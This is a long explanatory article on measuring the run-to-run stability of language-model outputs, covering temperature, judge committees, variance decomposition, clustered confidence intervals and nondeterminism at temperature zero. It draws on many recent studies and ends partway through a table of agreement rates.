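# Measuring the stability of language-model outputs with repeated sampling, temperature comparisons and committees of models

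## Why a language model gives different answers to the same question

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a great deal of text, that writes by predicting what comes next. When asked the same question twice, it will often give different answers, sometimes only in wording and sometimes in what they conclude. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent one physics problem to OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times every three hours for about three months, with the same wording and settings each time. The 6,930 solutions averaged 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The standard deviation was 0.26, so a typical solution scored about one step away from the average. A single answer could therefore have given a misleading picture of how well GPT-4o solves that problem.

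Evaluators want to know how much of a result would stay the same on a second attempt. They collect many answers to the same prompt (the text that goes into the model), compare answers at different values of a setting called temperature, and have several models score the same piece of work. Knowing where the variation comes from helps explain what these methods measure.

### Drawing one token at a time

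Models read and write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, stress that under controlled conditions chance plays no part in computing the probabilities and enters when the decoder draws a token.

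One complete output produced this way is called a sample, or run. Tschisgale and Wulff describe a model with a given prompt and settings as a probability distribution over all the texts it could produce, and each answer as one random draw from it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations that are only 20 tokens long.

A small early difference can grow because each token the model draws becomes part of the text it uses to compute all later scores. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support program built on a language model. After a complaint about a refund, a few tokens determine whether the program looks up the order or passes the case to a human, and the rest of the run depends on which it does.

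The same thing happens inside a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through single GPT-3.5 answers token by token. At each position, they swapped in other probable tokens and had the model finish the text 30 times from each. One question required the model to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until the chain of thought named Mia Sara instead. The outcomes then shifted sharply to the wrong answer.

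How often these abrupt shifts occur depends heavily on the task. In the same experiment, which used 30 questions per task, at least one shift occurred in 63% of the questions in a letter-manipulation exercise, 43% of those from a broad knowledge test, and none of those about coin flips. That experiment used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on two newer but small models, used far more repetitions, up to 1,000 per position. It found the same general pattern, in which the mix of final answers barely changes across most tokens but jumps at a few.

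Chance plays little part in the choice of most tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens of mathematical reasoning from the model Qwen3-8B. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The uncertain ones were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "because", which set the direction of the next step. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) tested whether such points affect the final answer by restarting solutions to mathematics problems from different places. Restarts at sharp rises in entropy produced about 1.36 times as many distinct final answers as restarts elsewhere. Two runs can therefore share long stretches of nearly identical text and still diverge at one word.

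### Temperature and greedy decoding

Temperature, written T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. If token i has the raw score z_i, its probability p_i is proportional to exp(z_i/T), where exp is the exponential function. Dividing by the total over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The term "temperature" comes from physics. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) explains that the formula for token probabilities has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probabilities of a physical system's states at a given temperature. The similarity is only mathematical, because a language model applies the formula again for each token, using scores that depend on the text so far.

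Suppose there are three possible tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the top token has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. Setting T = 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, which widens the gaps. Setting T = 2 halves the scores and narrows the gaps.

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 | Chance that two draws match |
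|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 39% |

The last column gives the chance that two independent draws pick the same token, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. At T = 1, the chances that both draws pick the first, second or third token are about 0.44, 0.06 and 0.01, respectively. Because of rounding, the probabilities in some rows add up to slightly more than one.

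The model's scores are 2, 1 and 0 in every row, but the agreement between draws falls from 77% to 39%. An evaluator who saw only the draws might well mistake the first row for a more confident model. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that temperature changes how widely the decoder explores the probabilities without changing the model's knowledge. Temperature doesn't change the scores that follow a given piece of text, but in longer outputs it can affect later scores by changing the text they depend on. A high temperature leads to stretches of text that would rarely come up at a low one.

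As the temperature T approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token. Setting T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software generally treats it as a special case and picks the highest-scoring token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. Repeated runs should then be identical because there is no random draw, but the output of models on shared servers can still vary somewhat.

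Greedy decoding also hides variation. In the example, it would return the top token every time, although the other two together have a third of the probability at T = 1. It also may not return the answer that sampling would produce most often. One opening word might have a probability of 0.6 and lead about equally often to three different answers, while another has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to a fourth. Greedy decoding would choose the first word and return an answer that appears in about 20% of samples, instead of the fourth answer, which appears in 40%.

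### Three ways to measure the variation

Evaluators now often use a language model, called a judge, to score or compare outputs such as essays, whether people or other models wrote them.

With repeated sampling, one judge grades the essay twenty times from the same prompt at the same settings. It might give 70 on eleven runs, 65 on six and 75 on three. The evaluator can then report an average of about 69 and a spread, whereas a single run would have given only one of the three grades. Another summary is the share of responses whose repeated scores are exactly equal. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses this measure, with each of two judges scoring every response three times. All such summaries assume that the model stays the same during sampling, which is not guaranteed with a commercial service. Tschisgale and Wulff traced about a fifth of the variation in their ten-run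 averages to daily and weekly rhythms.

A temperature-controlled comparison would have the judge grade the essay twenty times at T = 0, twenty times at T = 0.5 and twenty times at T = 1. The term covers two designs, however, and they answer different questions:

- **Holding temperature fixed while comparing models.** Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges at a temperature of zero, so that no difference between them could come from unequal temperature settings.
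- **Varying temperature while holding all else fixed.** *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test of one judge on 30 items, with five runs per item at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an item's score rose from 0.07 at T = 0 to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 1.01 at T = 1. The judge's average scores still put the items in much the same order, with a correlation of about 0.88 with the intended order at every temperature.

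Some experiments do both. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) compares models of two different architectures at each of four temperatures.

A committee is a group of different models that grade the same essay, with the evaluator combining their votes or scores. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had up to five models mark each piece of physics work and took the mean as the committee's mark. A committee can reveal that another judge would have graded the essay quite differently, which repeated grading by one judge cannot show.

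*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a study of essay grading, uses all three methods. Twelve judges each graded 977 Brazilian practice essays at least three times at a temperature of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference grades and the harshest 189 points below. Eleven of the judges also regraded some of the essays at a temperature of zero. The temperature setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge, but average harshness changed by nine points at most. Lowering the temperature would have made these judges look far more consistent but left the gap between them about the same.

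### Stability, accuracy and validity

Stability is how little an output or score changes when someone repeats the measurement. A claim about stability needs to specify what was repeated and what varied, because a judge that gives similar scores across twenty identical runs may still give different scores when the temperature changes. Accuracy is how often an answer or score matches the correct one. Validity is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure.

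A judge that gives an essay 75 on all twenty runs when the correct grade is 60 is perfectly stable but wrong every time. More runs will not help, because the error is a bias that stays the same each time. One essay cannot show whether the judge's grades are valid, which is a separate question from whether they are accurate. If the judge marks every essay 15 points too high, its grades still put the essays in the right order, and a teacher could use them to find the weakest writers. But if it gives 75 to any long essay, its grades measure length rather than quality.

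Language models used as judges can be more consistent than accurate. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), models scored conversations against set criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the models agreed with their own repeated scores at 0.89 to 0.97, but with human raters at only 0.56 to 0.75.

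Stability can also change a lot while accuracy barely changes. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked small models each multiple-choice question ten times. When the temperature was raised from 0.3 to 1, the share of questions on which Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose the same option at least nine times out of ten fell from 79% to 50%, while its average accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%. At 0.3, the model chose the same wrong option at least nine times out of ten on 22% of all questions.

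The difference between accuracy and validity is harder to see. Essays have no answer key, so a mark usually counts as correct if it is close to what human markers gave. When Yeadon and colleagues showed their models sample physics essays with the human marks attached, the committee's marks came within about 3 points out of 100 of the human average. Yet the correlation between the committee's ranking of the essays and the human ranking was 0.03, almost zero. The models had apparently learned what range of marks to give but not which essays deserved the higher ones. The average rank correlation among the human markers themselves was only 0.05, so there may have been no reliable ranking for the models to match.

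## What repeated runs reveal about the uncertainty of a score

Most published scores for language models come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test items such as exam questions or programming problems. The score is usually the average result over the items. It depends partly on luck, because the model may happen to produce good or bad answers and the test may happen to contain items that suit the model. Repeating the test directly shows only the first kind of luck, since the items stay the same, but a few repeats are enough to separate the two kinds and estimate the size of each.

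### Item variance and run variance

Suppose a test has N items and the model answers each item R times, passing (1) or failing (0) on each run. The model has probability p_i of passing item i on any one run. The result has variance p_i(1 − p_i), which is zero if the model always passes or always fails and peaks at 0.25 if it passes half the time. The run variance is the average of p_i(1 − p_i) over all the items. The item variance is the variance of the p_i, so it is large when the model usually passes some items and almost never passes others.

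Averaging R independent runs of an item divides its run variance by R but leaves p_i where it was. If the evaluator treats the items as a random draw from a larger population of similar items, the two parts add up, and averaging over N items divides their sum by N:

variance of the score = (item variance + run variance/R) / N

The square root of this is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured score typically falls from the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of such items. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score.

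Suppose a test has 100 items, with an item variance of 0.15 and a run variance of 0.05, which add up to 0.20. For pass-or-fail results, this sum equals the average score times one minus the average score, so the figures fit a model that passes about 72% of the time. With a single run, the variance of the score is 0.20/100, or 0.002, and the standard error is 4.5 percentage points.

| Items | Runs per item | Answers needed | Standard error for items of this kind | Standard error for these exact items |
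|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.9 | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Running the whole test five times lowers the error from 4.5 to 4.0 points, and more runs would not bring it below 3.9. Doubling the number of items instead lowers the error to 3.2 points and takes far fewer answers than five runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also finds that, for a given number of answers, the variance is smallest with as many items as possible and few runs of each.

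The last column applies when an evaluator cares only about the items on the test. Item variance then drops out, so the variance of the score is the run variance divided by N × R, and more runs can shrink the error as far as the budget allows. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving test with published questions and a set of important unsolved problems. Such cases are rare because most benchmarks are supposed to measure an ability that extends beyond their own items.

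Researchers in educational measurement have split scores into such components since at least the 1970s, in what they call generalizability theory. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the same mathematics for language models when most developers published benchmark scores without error bars. Miller advised adding runs until the run variance divided by R is much smaller than the item variance. In his worked example, the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the run variance (1/6) twice the item variance (1/12). Compared with one run per item, two runs reduce the total variance by a third, four by half, and unlimited runs by two thirds. When a model answers in a single token, the evaluator can use the probability the model gives to the correct token instead of repeating runs.

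### The ceiling on what repetition can buy

Miller assumed an even spread of difficulty, and the value of repetition depends heavily on that spread. The usual summary of it is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the item variance divided by the sum of the item and run variances. In the 100-item example, the ICC is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. It is also the correlation between two runs on the same item. An ICC of 1 means that every item either always passes or always fails, while an ICC of 0 means that the results of one run don't help predict which items will pass on the next.

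Models with the same average score can have very different ICCs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, a paper on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), compares two evaluations with 73% accuracy, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. For pass-or-fail tasks, those figures imply run variances of about 0.07 and 0.14. A model can still be quite dependable with a low ICC. One that passes every item 95% of the time has an ICC of zero because its pass rate is the same on every item.

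The variance ceiling is the largest factor by which repeated runs can reduce the variance of a score. It equals the variance with one run divided by the variance with unlimited runs, which is 1 + run variance/item variance, or 1/ICC. The ceiling in the example is 1.33, and because the width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited runs would make the example's interval only 13% narrower.

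Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the ceiling on real models. They collected the 100 most recent free problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing programming, and dropped one because some responses to it never arrived. Sixteen models from five providers wrote Python solutions to the remaining 99. Each model answered every problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it. LeetCode's automatic checker passed or failed each of the 15,840 programs.

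The median ceiling under the detailed prompt was 1.34, with a range from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures exclude two models that ran with inconsistent settings. Unlimited repetition could narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the typical model and 23% for the most variable one. The gain is limited because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of problems, which left few problems with mixed results to average over. The minimal prompt gave nearly the same median ceiling, 1.29.

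It is less clear how well these numbers apply to other tests. Run variance depends on temperature, and the experiment's temperature of 0.3 is lower than many evaluators use. A test with more problems of medium difficulty would also have a higher ceiling, as in Miller's example, where it is 3. In the experiment, the four highest-scoring models all had ceilings above 1.5. They solved most of the problems, which left little item variance, so chance accounted for a larger share of the variance.

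### Items are more expensive than runs

The advice to add items instead of runs assumes that new items are free. Writing a good problem and checking its answer can take an expert hours, while another run may cost a few cents. If a new item costs c_item and one run costs c_run, a test costs N × (c_item + R × c_run) in total. For a fixed budget, the variance of the score is lowest when

R = √( (run variance/item variance) × (c_item/c_run) )

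In the 100-item example, where the run variance is a third of the item variance, the best choice is √(27/3), or three, runs of each item if a new item costs 27 times as much as a run. For Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, five runs were the best choice if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run. The same formula gives an optimum above one run once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. But runs come in whole numbers, so on a fixed budget, running every problem twice reduces the error only once a new problem costs more than about seven runs.

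A wrong guess about costs has little effect on the width of the interval. Five runs would give an interval only 1.3% wider than the best design if problems were ten times as expensive as guessed, and 9% wider if they were a tenth as expensive.

### Why pooling all the runs misleads

For a test with 100 items and five runs, the table shows that the correct standard error is 4.0 points for new items of the same kind and 1.0 point for these exact items. Treating the 500 results as independent gives a variance of 0.20/500 and a standard error of 2.0 points, which is half the correct figure for new items and twice the correct figure for these exact items.

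The pooled standard error is too small for generalizing to new items, because five runs of one item provide much less information than single runs of five different items. Pooling understates the variance by a factor called the design effect, 1 + (R − 1) × ICC, where R is the number of runs per item and ICC is the correlation between runs of the same item. Here the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, so the standard error is too small by a factor of 2. For the exact items on the test, the pooled standard error is too large, because it counts lasting differences in difficulty as random noise between runs.

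The real data gave almost the same result as the example. Zhou and colleagues found that pooled intervals were too narrow by a median factor of 2.05 for new problems and too wide by a median factor of 1.96 for the fixed set. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%, with a pooled interval 8.6 points wide. The correct widths were 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 points for the 99 problems on the test. In simulations where the model's true average on new problems was known, pooled "95%" intervals contained it only 60% to 72% of the time.

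A clustered interval avoids the mistake by keeping all the runs of an item together. To compute one with the bootstrap, the evaluator draws 99 problems at random from the original 99, allowing repeats, then redraws the runs within each chosen problem and recalculates the score. After a couple of thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. A simpler method is to average each item's runs and calculate the standard error from those N averages. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a modified model has lost accuracy, also recommends averaging by item, because treating repeats as independent makes its significance tests unreliable.

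Questions can form clusters too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller grouped the questions by passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Correct confidence intervals can make a ranking much less informative. When Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models by score, 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs were too close to separate with 95% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 86.7%, but came first in only 57% of the bootstrap rounds. The three pairs that could be separated were 6.9 to 8.3 points apart, and the largest gap among the other 12 was 5.5 points.

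### Comparing two models on the same items

Repeating runs is more worthwhile when comparing two models than when scoring one. If both models are scored on the same items, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and much of that effect cancels in the difference. The random variation between runs does not cancel, because each model's answers are sampled separately.

Suppose two models each have the variances in the example, and their p_i have a correlation of 0.9, meaning largely the same items are hard for both. The item variance of the difference between their scores is 2 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.03, and the run variances add up to 0.10. On 100 items, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points with one run and 2.2 with five. Doubling the items instead would give 2.5. Repeated runs can reduce the variance of the difference by a factor of up to 4.33, compared with 1.33 for one model's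 score, which is why five runs help more here than doubling the items.

Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang, a researcher at Meta, found that variance between runs made up most of the variance in paired differences on most benchmarks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant when an evaluator compares their overall scores from single runs. Either comparing the models task by task or averaging over many runs lowers that threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

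These results are compatible with Zhou and colleagues'. The ceiling of 1.34 applies to one model's score on problems of a given kind, while Wang's figures apply to the gap between two models. Pairing also helps more when the models are alike, because similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Among Wang's examples, the benefit was largest for two models trained separately from the same starting point. Zhou and colleagues also compared their models problem by problem, with five runs each, and still could not separate most neighboring models on 99 problems.

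If a language model marks the answers, the score has another source of error, because a judge may be consistently more generous to one model than to another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) includes this error in its variance formula and shows that only adding judges, not adding items, reduces it.

### Steady averages can hide changing results

A benchmark's average may barely change between runs while results on individual items change much more. Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, tested whether models can write correct input for particle-physics software. They ran ten models five times each on 28 tasks, using the same prompts and settings. Ordinary code scored the outputs, so all the variation came from the models. The standard deviation of a model's mean score across its five runs averaged 0.0126 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet 49 of the 280 model-task pairs (17.5%) passed on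 some runs and failed on others.

The contrast has two causes. The mean score gives partial credit, so a single wrong beam energy may make a task fail but lower its score only slightly. Gains and losses on different tasks also offset each other. About five tasks per model switched between passing and failing at some point, but the number passed on each run had a standard deviation of only about one. The averages are reliable enough for comparing the ten models on such work, except where models are only a task or two apart, but the 17.5% matters more to a physicist who needs one particular file to be right.

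The size of the test also matters, because the run-to-run variance of an average is the run variance divided by N, the number of questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic language models, reports results from three runs of each model on every benchmark. Almost 90% of the scores had a standard deviation below 1 point, and the exceptions were mostly on small tests. The standard deviation averaged 3.1 points on a test with 100 questions and stayed at or below 0.2 on several tests with thousands.

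The standard deviation across repeated runs doesn't measure the full uncertainty of a score, because it leaves out item variance, the variation that comes from which questions are on the test. On a test of about 180 questions on Arab culture, the largest Jais 3 model scored 88.1% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points across runs. Including item variance as well gives a standard error of about 2.4 points for a single run.

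Another problem is that a small change in points can be proportionally large when scores are low. In *KernelGenBench*, Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt 210 tasks in writing low-level code for AI chips five times. It solved 20, 24, 26, 21 and 20 of them. The standard deviation is only about one percentage point, but the best run solved 30% more tasks than the worst. Most of the paper's results for agents come from single runs, because the study had already used more than 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000.

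### How many runs are enough

The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on what the runs are for. Measuring run variance requires at least two, because a single run gives no way to separate run variance from item variance. With exactly two, the estimate is half the share of items on which the runs disagree, so a run variance of 0.05 means they disagree on about one item in ten. To get the item variance, the evaluator then divides the run variance by the number of runs and subtracts the result from the variance of the item averages.

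Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs. They checked this by estimating the ceiling from two runs on half of their problems and comparing the estimate with the ceiling for the other half. The average error was about 0.26, which is large relative to a typical ceiling of 1.34. Even five runs left an error of 0.16, because the two halves contained different problems. Two or three runs will show whether more would be worth the money, but they won't give a precise estimate of the ceiling.

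Another goal is to distinguish between versions of a system on one task. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the ICC for this, with versions in place of items, to measure the share of variance in single-run scores that comes from real differences between versions. The average of R runs has a reliability of R × ICC/(1 + (R − 1) × ICC), and a common target is 0.8. Reaching it takes two runs if the ICC is 0.75, four if it is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.3.

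Sometimes the score of a single item matters in its own right. Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion (2026), in *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate photographs of university lecture boards from 1 to 10. They submitted one photograph 5,000 times, and Claude rated its readability 9 on 4,324 runs and 8 on the other 676. When they averaged random subsets of these scores, the error of the average fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. They judged that the error had nearly levelled off at around 50 runs, and used 50 for each of their 2,645 photographs.

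However, a curve of that shape has no natural stopping point. Halving the error always takes four times as many runs, and where the curve looks flat depends on how the graph is drawn. It is better to choose the precision first. A single readability score for that photograph has a standard deviation of 0.34, so 12 runs give a standard error of 0.1 and 47 give 0.05. Other photographs need more runs. With an earlier prompt, the scores for two boards had standard deviations of 0.48 and 0.75, so the second would need about two and a half times as many runs as the first for the same precision.

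Fifty runs were also more than the study needed for its main comparison, which related each course's average score to student ratings. Each course had about 47 photographs, so even with one run per photograph, chance variation between runs would have shifted a course average by less than 0.1 points. More runs also do not bring a score closer to human opinion. The averaged readability scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with the average of four human raters' scores.

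### Small tests and Bayesian methods

Evaluators tend to repeat small tests most often. *When LLMs get significantly worse* notes that in late 2025 the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a public ranking of models, included ten runs of a 30-problem mathematics competition but only one run of a general knowledge test with over 12,000 questions. With the variances from the 100-item example, running a 30-item test ten times instead of once would lower the standard error from 4.1 points to 1.3 for a score on those exact problems, but only from 8.2 to 7.2 for an estimate of performance on competition problems in general.

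The usual formula can also mislead on small tests. If a model answers all 30 problems correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model would never fail. Bayesian methods handle this case better. They start from a prior, which is how plausible each success rate was considered before the test, and update it with the results. If all rates were considered equally plausible, 30 correct answers out of 30 give a 95% probability that the model's true success rate is above about 0.91.

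Zhou and colleagues cite three examples of this work from 2025. Bowyer and colleagues showed that standard intervals fail on small benchmarks, and advised against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Luettgau and colleagues developed HiBayES, which fits hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation data, so each group's estimate also draws on results from related groups. Hariri and colleagues replace pass@k, a common measure of whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, with Bayesian estimates of a model's chance of success.

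The effect of this choice depends on the test. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with 99 problems, ordinary 95% clustered intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time. At that size, and with scores well away from 0 and 100%, the shortfall was minor compared with the error caused by pooling runs. A Bayesian analysis that treated every run as an independent item would make the same mistake as pooling.

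### Are the runs independent?

All of these formulas assume that repeated runs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. A company that serves a model over the internet could violate this assumption without anyone noticing. If it stored the first answer and returned it each time, five runs would contain only one sample, and the measured run variance would be zero. If it changed the software or hardware during a test, runs from the same hour would resemble each other more than runs from different days.

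Zhou and colleagues checked for such problems. Under the detailed prompt, the average pass rates for runs labeled one to five were all between 59.5% and 60.3%, about as much variation as chance would produce. The check is weak because they sent all five requests for a problem in one large batch and don't know in what order the providers processed them. They could not have detected a slow drift or a stored answer returned every time.

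The most direct test of change over time is Tschisgale and Wulff's three-month experiment with GPT-4o. They split the series of ten-run averages into cycles of different lengths and found six that were statistically significant, lasting from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. They estimate that these cycles account for a fifth of the variation. Together, the cycles moved the average score by 0.14 between its highest and lowest points. They suggest that providers lower the quality of their service when their servers are busy, but did not test this. They found no trend across the three months.

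The study's own figures cast doubt on the cycles it reports. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent draws from an unchanging distribution should have a variance of 0.26²/10, or 0.0068. The variance of the actual averages, calculated from the reported results, was about 0.0069. Chance alone accounts for nearly all of this, whereas real cycles of the reported size should have raised it to about 0.0080. The significance test was also lenient, because it applied a 5% threshold separately to each of about 88 frequencies, and around four should have crossed it by chance. There may still be a smaller cycle in the data, but the estimate that cycles explain a fifth of the variance is probably too high. The experiment also covered only one problem and one model.

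Larger swings do occur when other parts of the evaluation can vary as well as the model. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks in which agents use external tools and a language model judges the results. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the tasks had varied independently within each run, the expected standard deviation would have been at most 4.7 points, and lower if some tasks were harder than others. With only 23 runs, the excess might be chance, or something may have affected many tasks in the same run. Part of the variation came from the judge, which wrote new marking criteria for each task every time.

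Repeated runs on a commercial service measure the whole service, including any changes the provider makes. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) analyzes 12,000 responses to a request for unusual uses of plastic bottles. It reports that 11% to 34% of the variance was between repeats of the same prompt to the same model, but acknowledges that this figure may include effects of server load and model updates as well as sampling.

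Evaluators can guard against some of this by recording the time of each request and alternating between the models they compare, so that a temporary drop in performance affects all of them. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading the runs evenly over at least a week. Running a model on one's own computer, as Singh and Vempati did, rules out changes by a provider, but this works only for models that developers have released for download.

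## What temperature controls and what it leaves uncontrolled

Evaluators often set the temperature to zero, which means greedy decoding, to remove variation between runs. Many commercial services, and the open-source programs researchers use to run models on their own hardware, still return different answers to the same prompt at this setting. Temperature controls only how the decoder chooses among the model's scores for possible next tokens, and those scores can change slightly from one run to the next.

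### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The changes come from rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a large model performs billions of additions for every token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an example in which adding the same eight numbers in different orders produces 102 different totals.

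Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that parallel processing mostly doesn't explain why the order of addition varies in language models, though many engineers had assumed it did. GPUs, the chips that run most models, do thousands of calculations in parallel, and some GPU programs add up the results in whatever order they arrive, but generating text normally uses none of these programs. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, because the software fixes the order in advance.

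The number of requests that the server is handling does vary. Servers process requests from many users together, in a batch, because this is much faster than taking them one at a time. A large batch has enough work to keep all the chip's cores busy, so each core can add up a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives the pieces to different cores and then adds the partial results. In the example above, one core alone would get 1230. Two cores, one holding the 1230 and the other adding 4 and 4, would get 1240.

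The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A server that received the same set of requests twice would give the same answers twice, but a user cannot see or control the other requests. The article calls software batch-invariant if its result for a request is the same whatever the size of the batch.

These rounding differences are tiny and have no effect when one token scores well above the rest. When two tokens are almost tied, however, a rounding difference can change which one scores highest, and from then on the two runs continue different texts.

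To see how often this happens, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would have matched word for word at most 8% of the time. All of the answers shared their first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and the other eight with "New York City". Both are correct, and many such differences are harmless. Because 992 runs still agreed at that point, most of the 80 versions must have split off later.

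### The price of repeatable answers

The lab then rewrote the model's three operations that involve long sums so that each always adds in the same order. The hardest was attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Standard software might divide a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 when it has four cores to fill, and into a different number of pieces when the server is busier. The batch-invariant version always uses pieces of 256 tokens, so it divides the same text into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

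The fix makes the model slower. On one GPU, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention program reduced that to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard time. The lab had made little effort to optimize the code, so the slowdown may shrink. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. That mode builds on the lab's work.

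Repeatability helps researchers find bugs and check each other's results, but it doesn't make an answer more representative of what the model would usually write. Five runs at temperature zero in a deterministic mode amount to a single sample. Moving the model to a different type of GPU or updating the software can still change the answers, because either may change the order of the additions.

### How often answers agree at temperature zero

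Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, introduced a measure of this variation called the total agreement rate, which is the percentage of questions on which all N runs agree, whether or not the answer is right. One version compares the raw text, so a single changed character counts as a disagreement. The other compares only the final answer, so "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as the same.

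In one study, five models each answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times, at temperature zero with a fixed random seed (the number that starts a random number generator). Accuracy on the same test differed by up to 15 percentage points between a model's best and worst runs. The table shows results for GPT-4o when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Task | Median accuracy | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
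|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 98.8% | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| Public relations | 76.4% | 92.7% | 37.3% |
| Professional accounting | 74.5% | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 69.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
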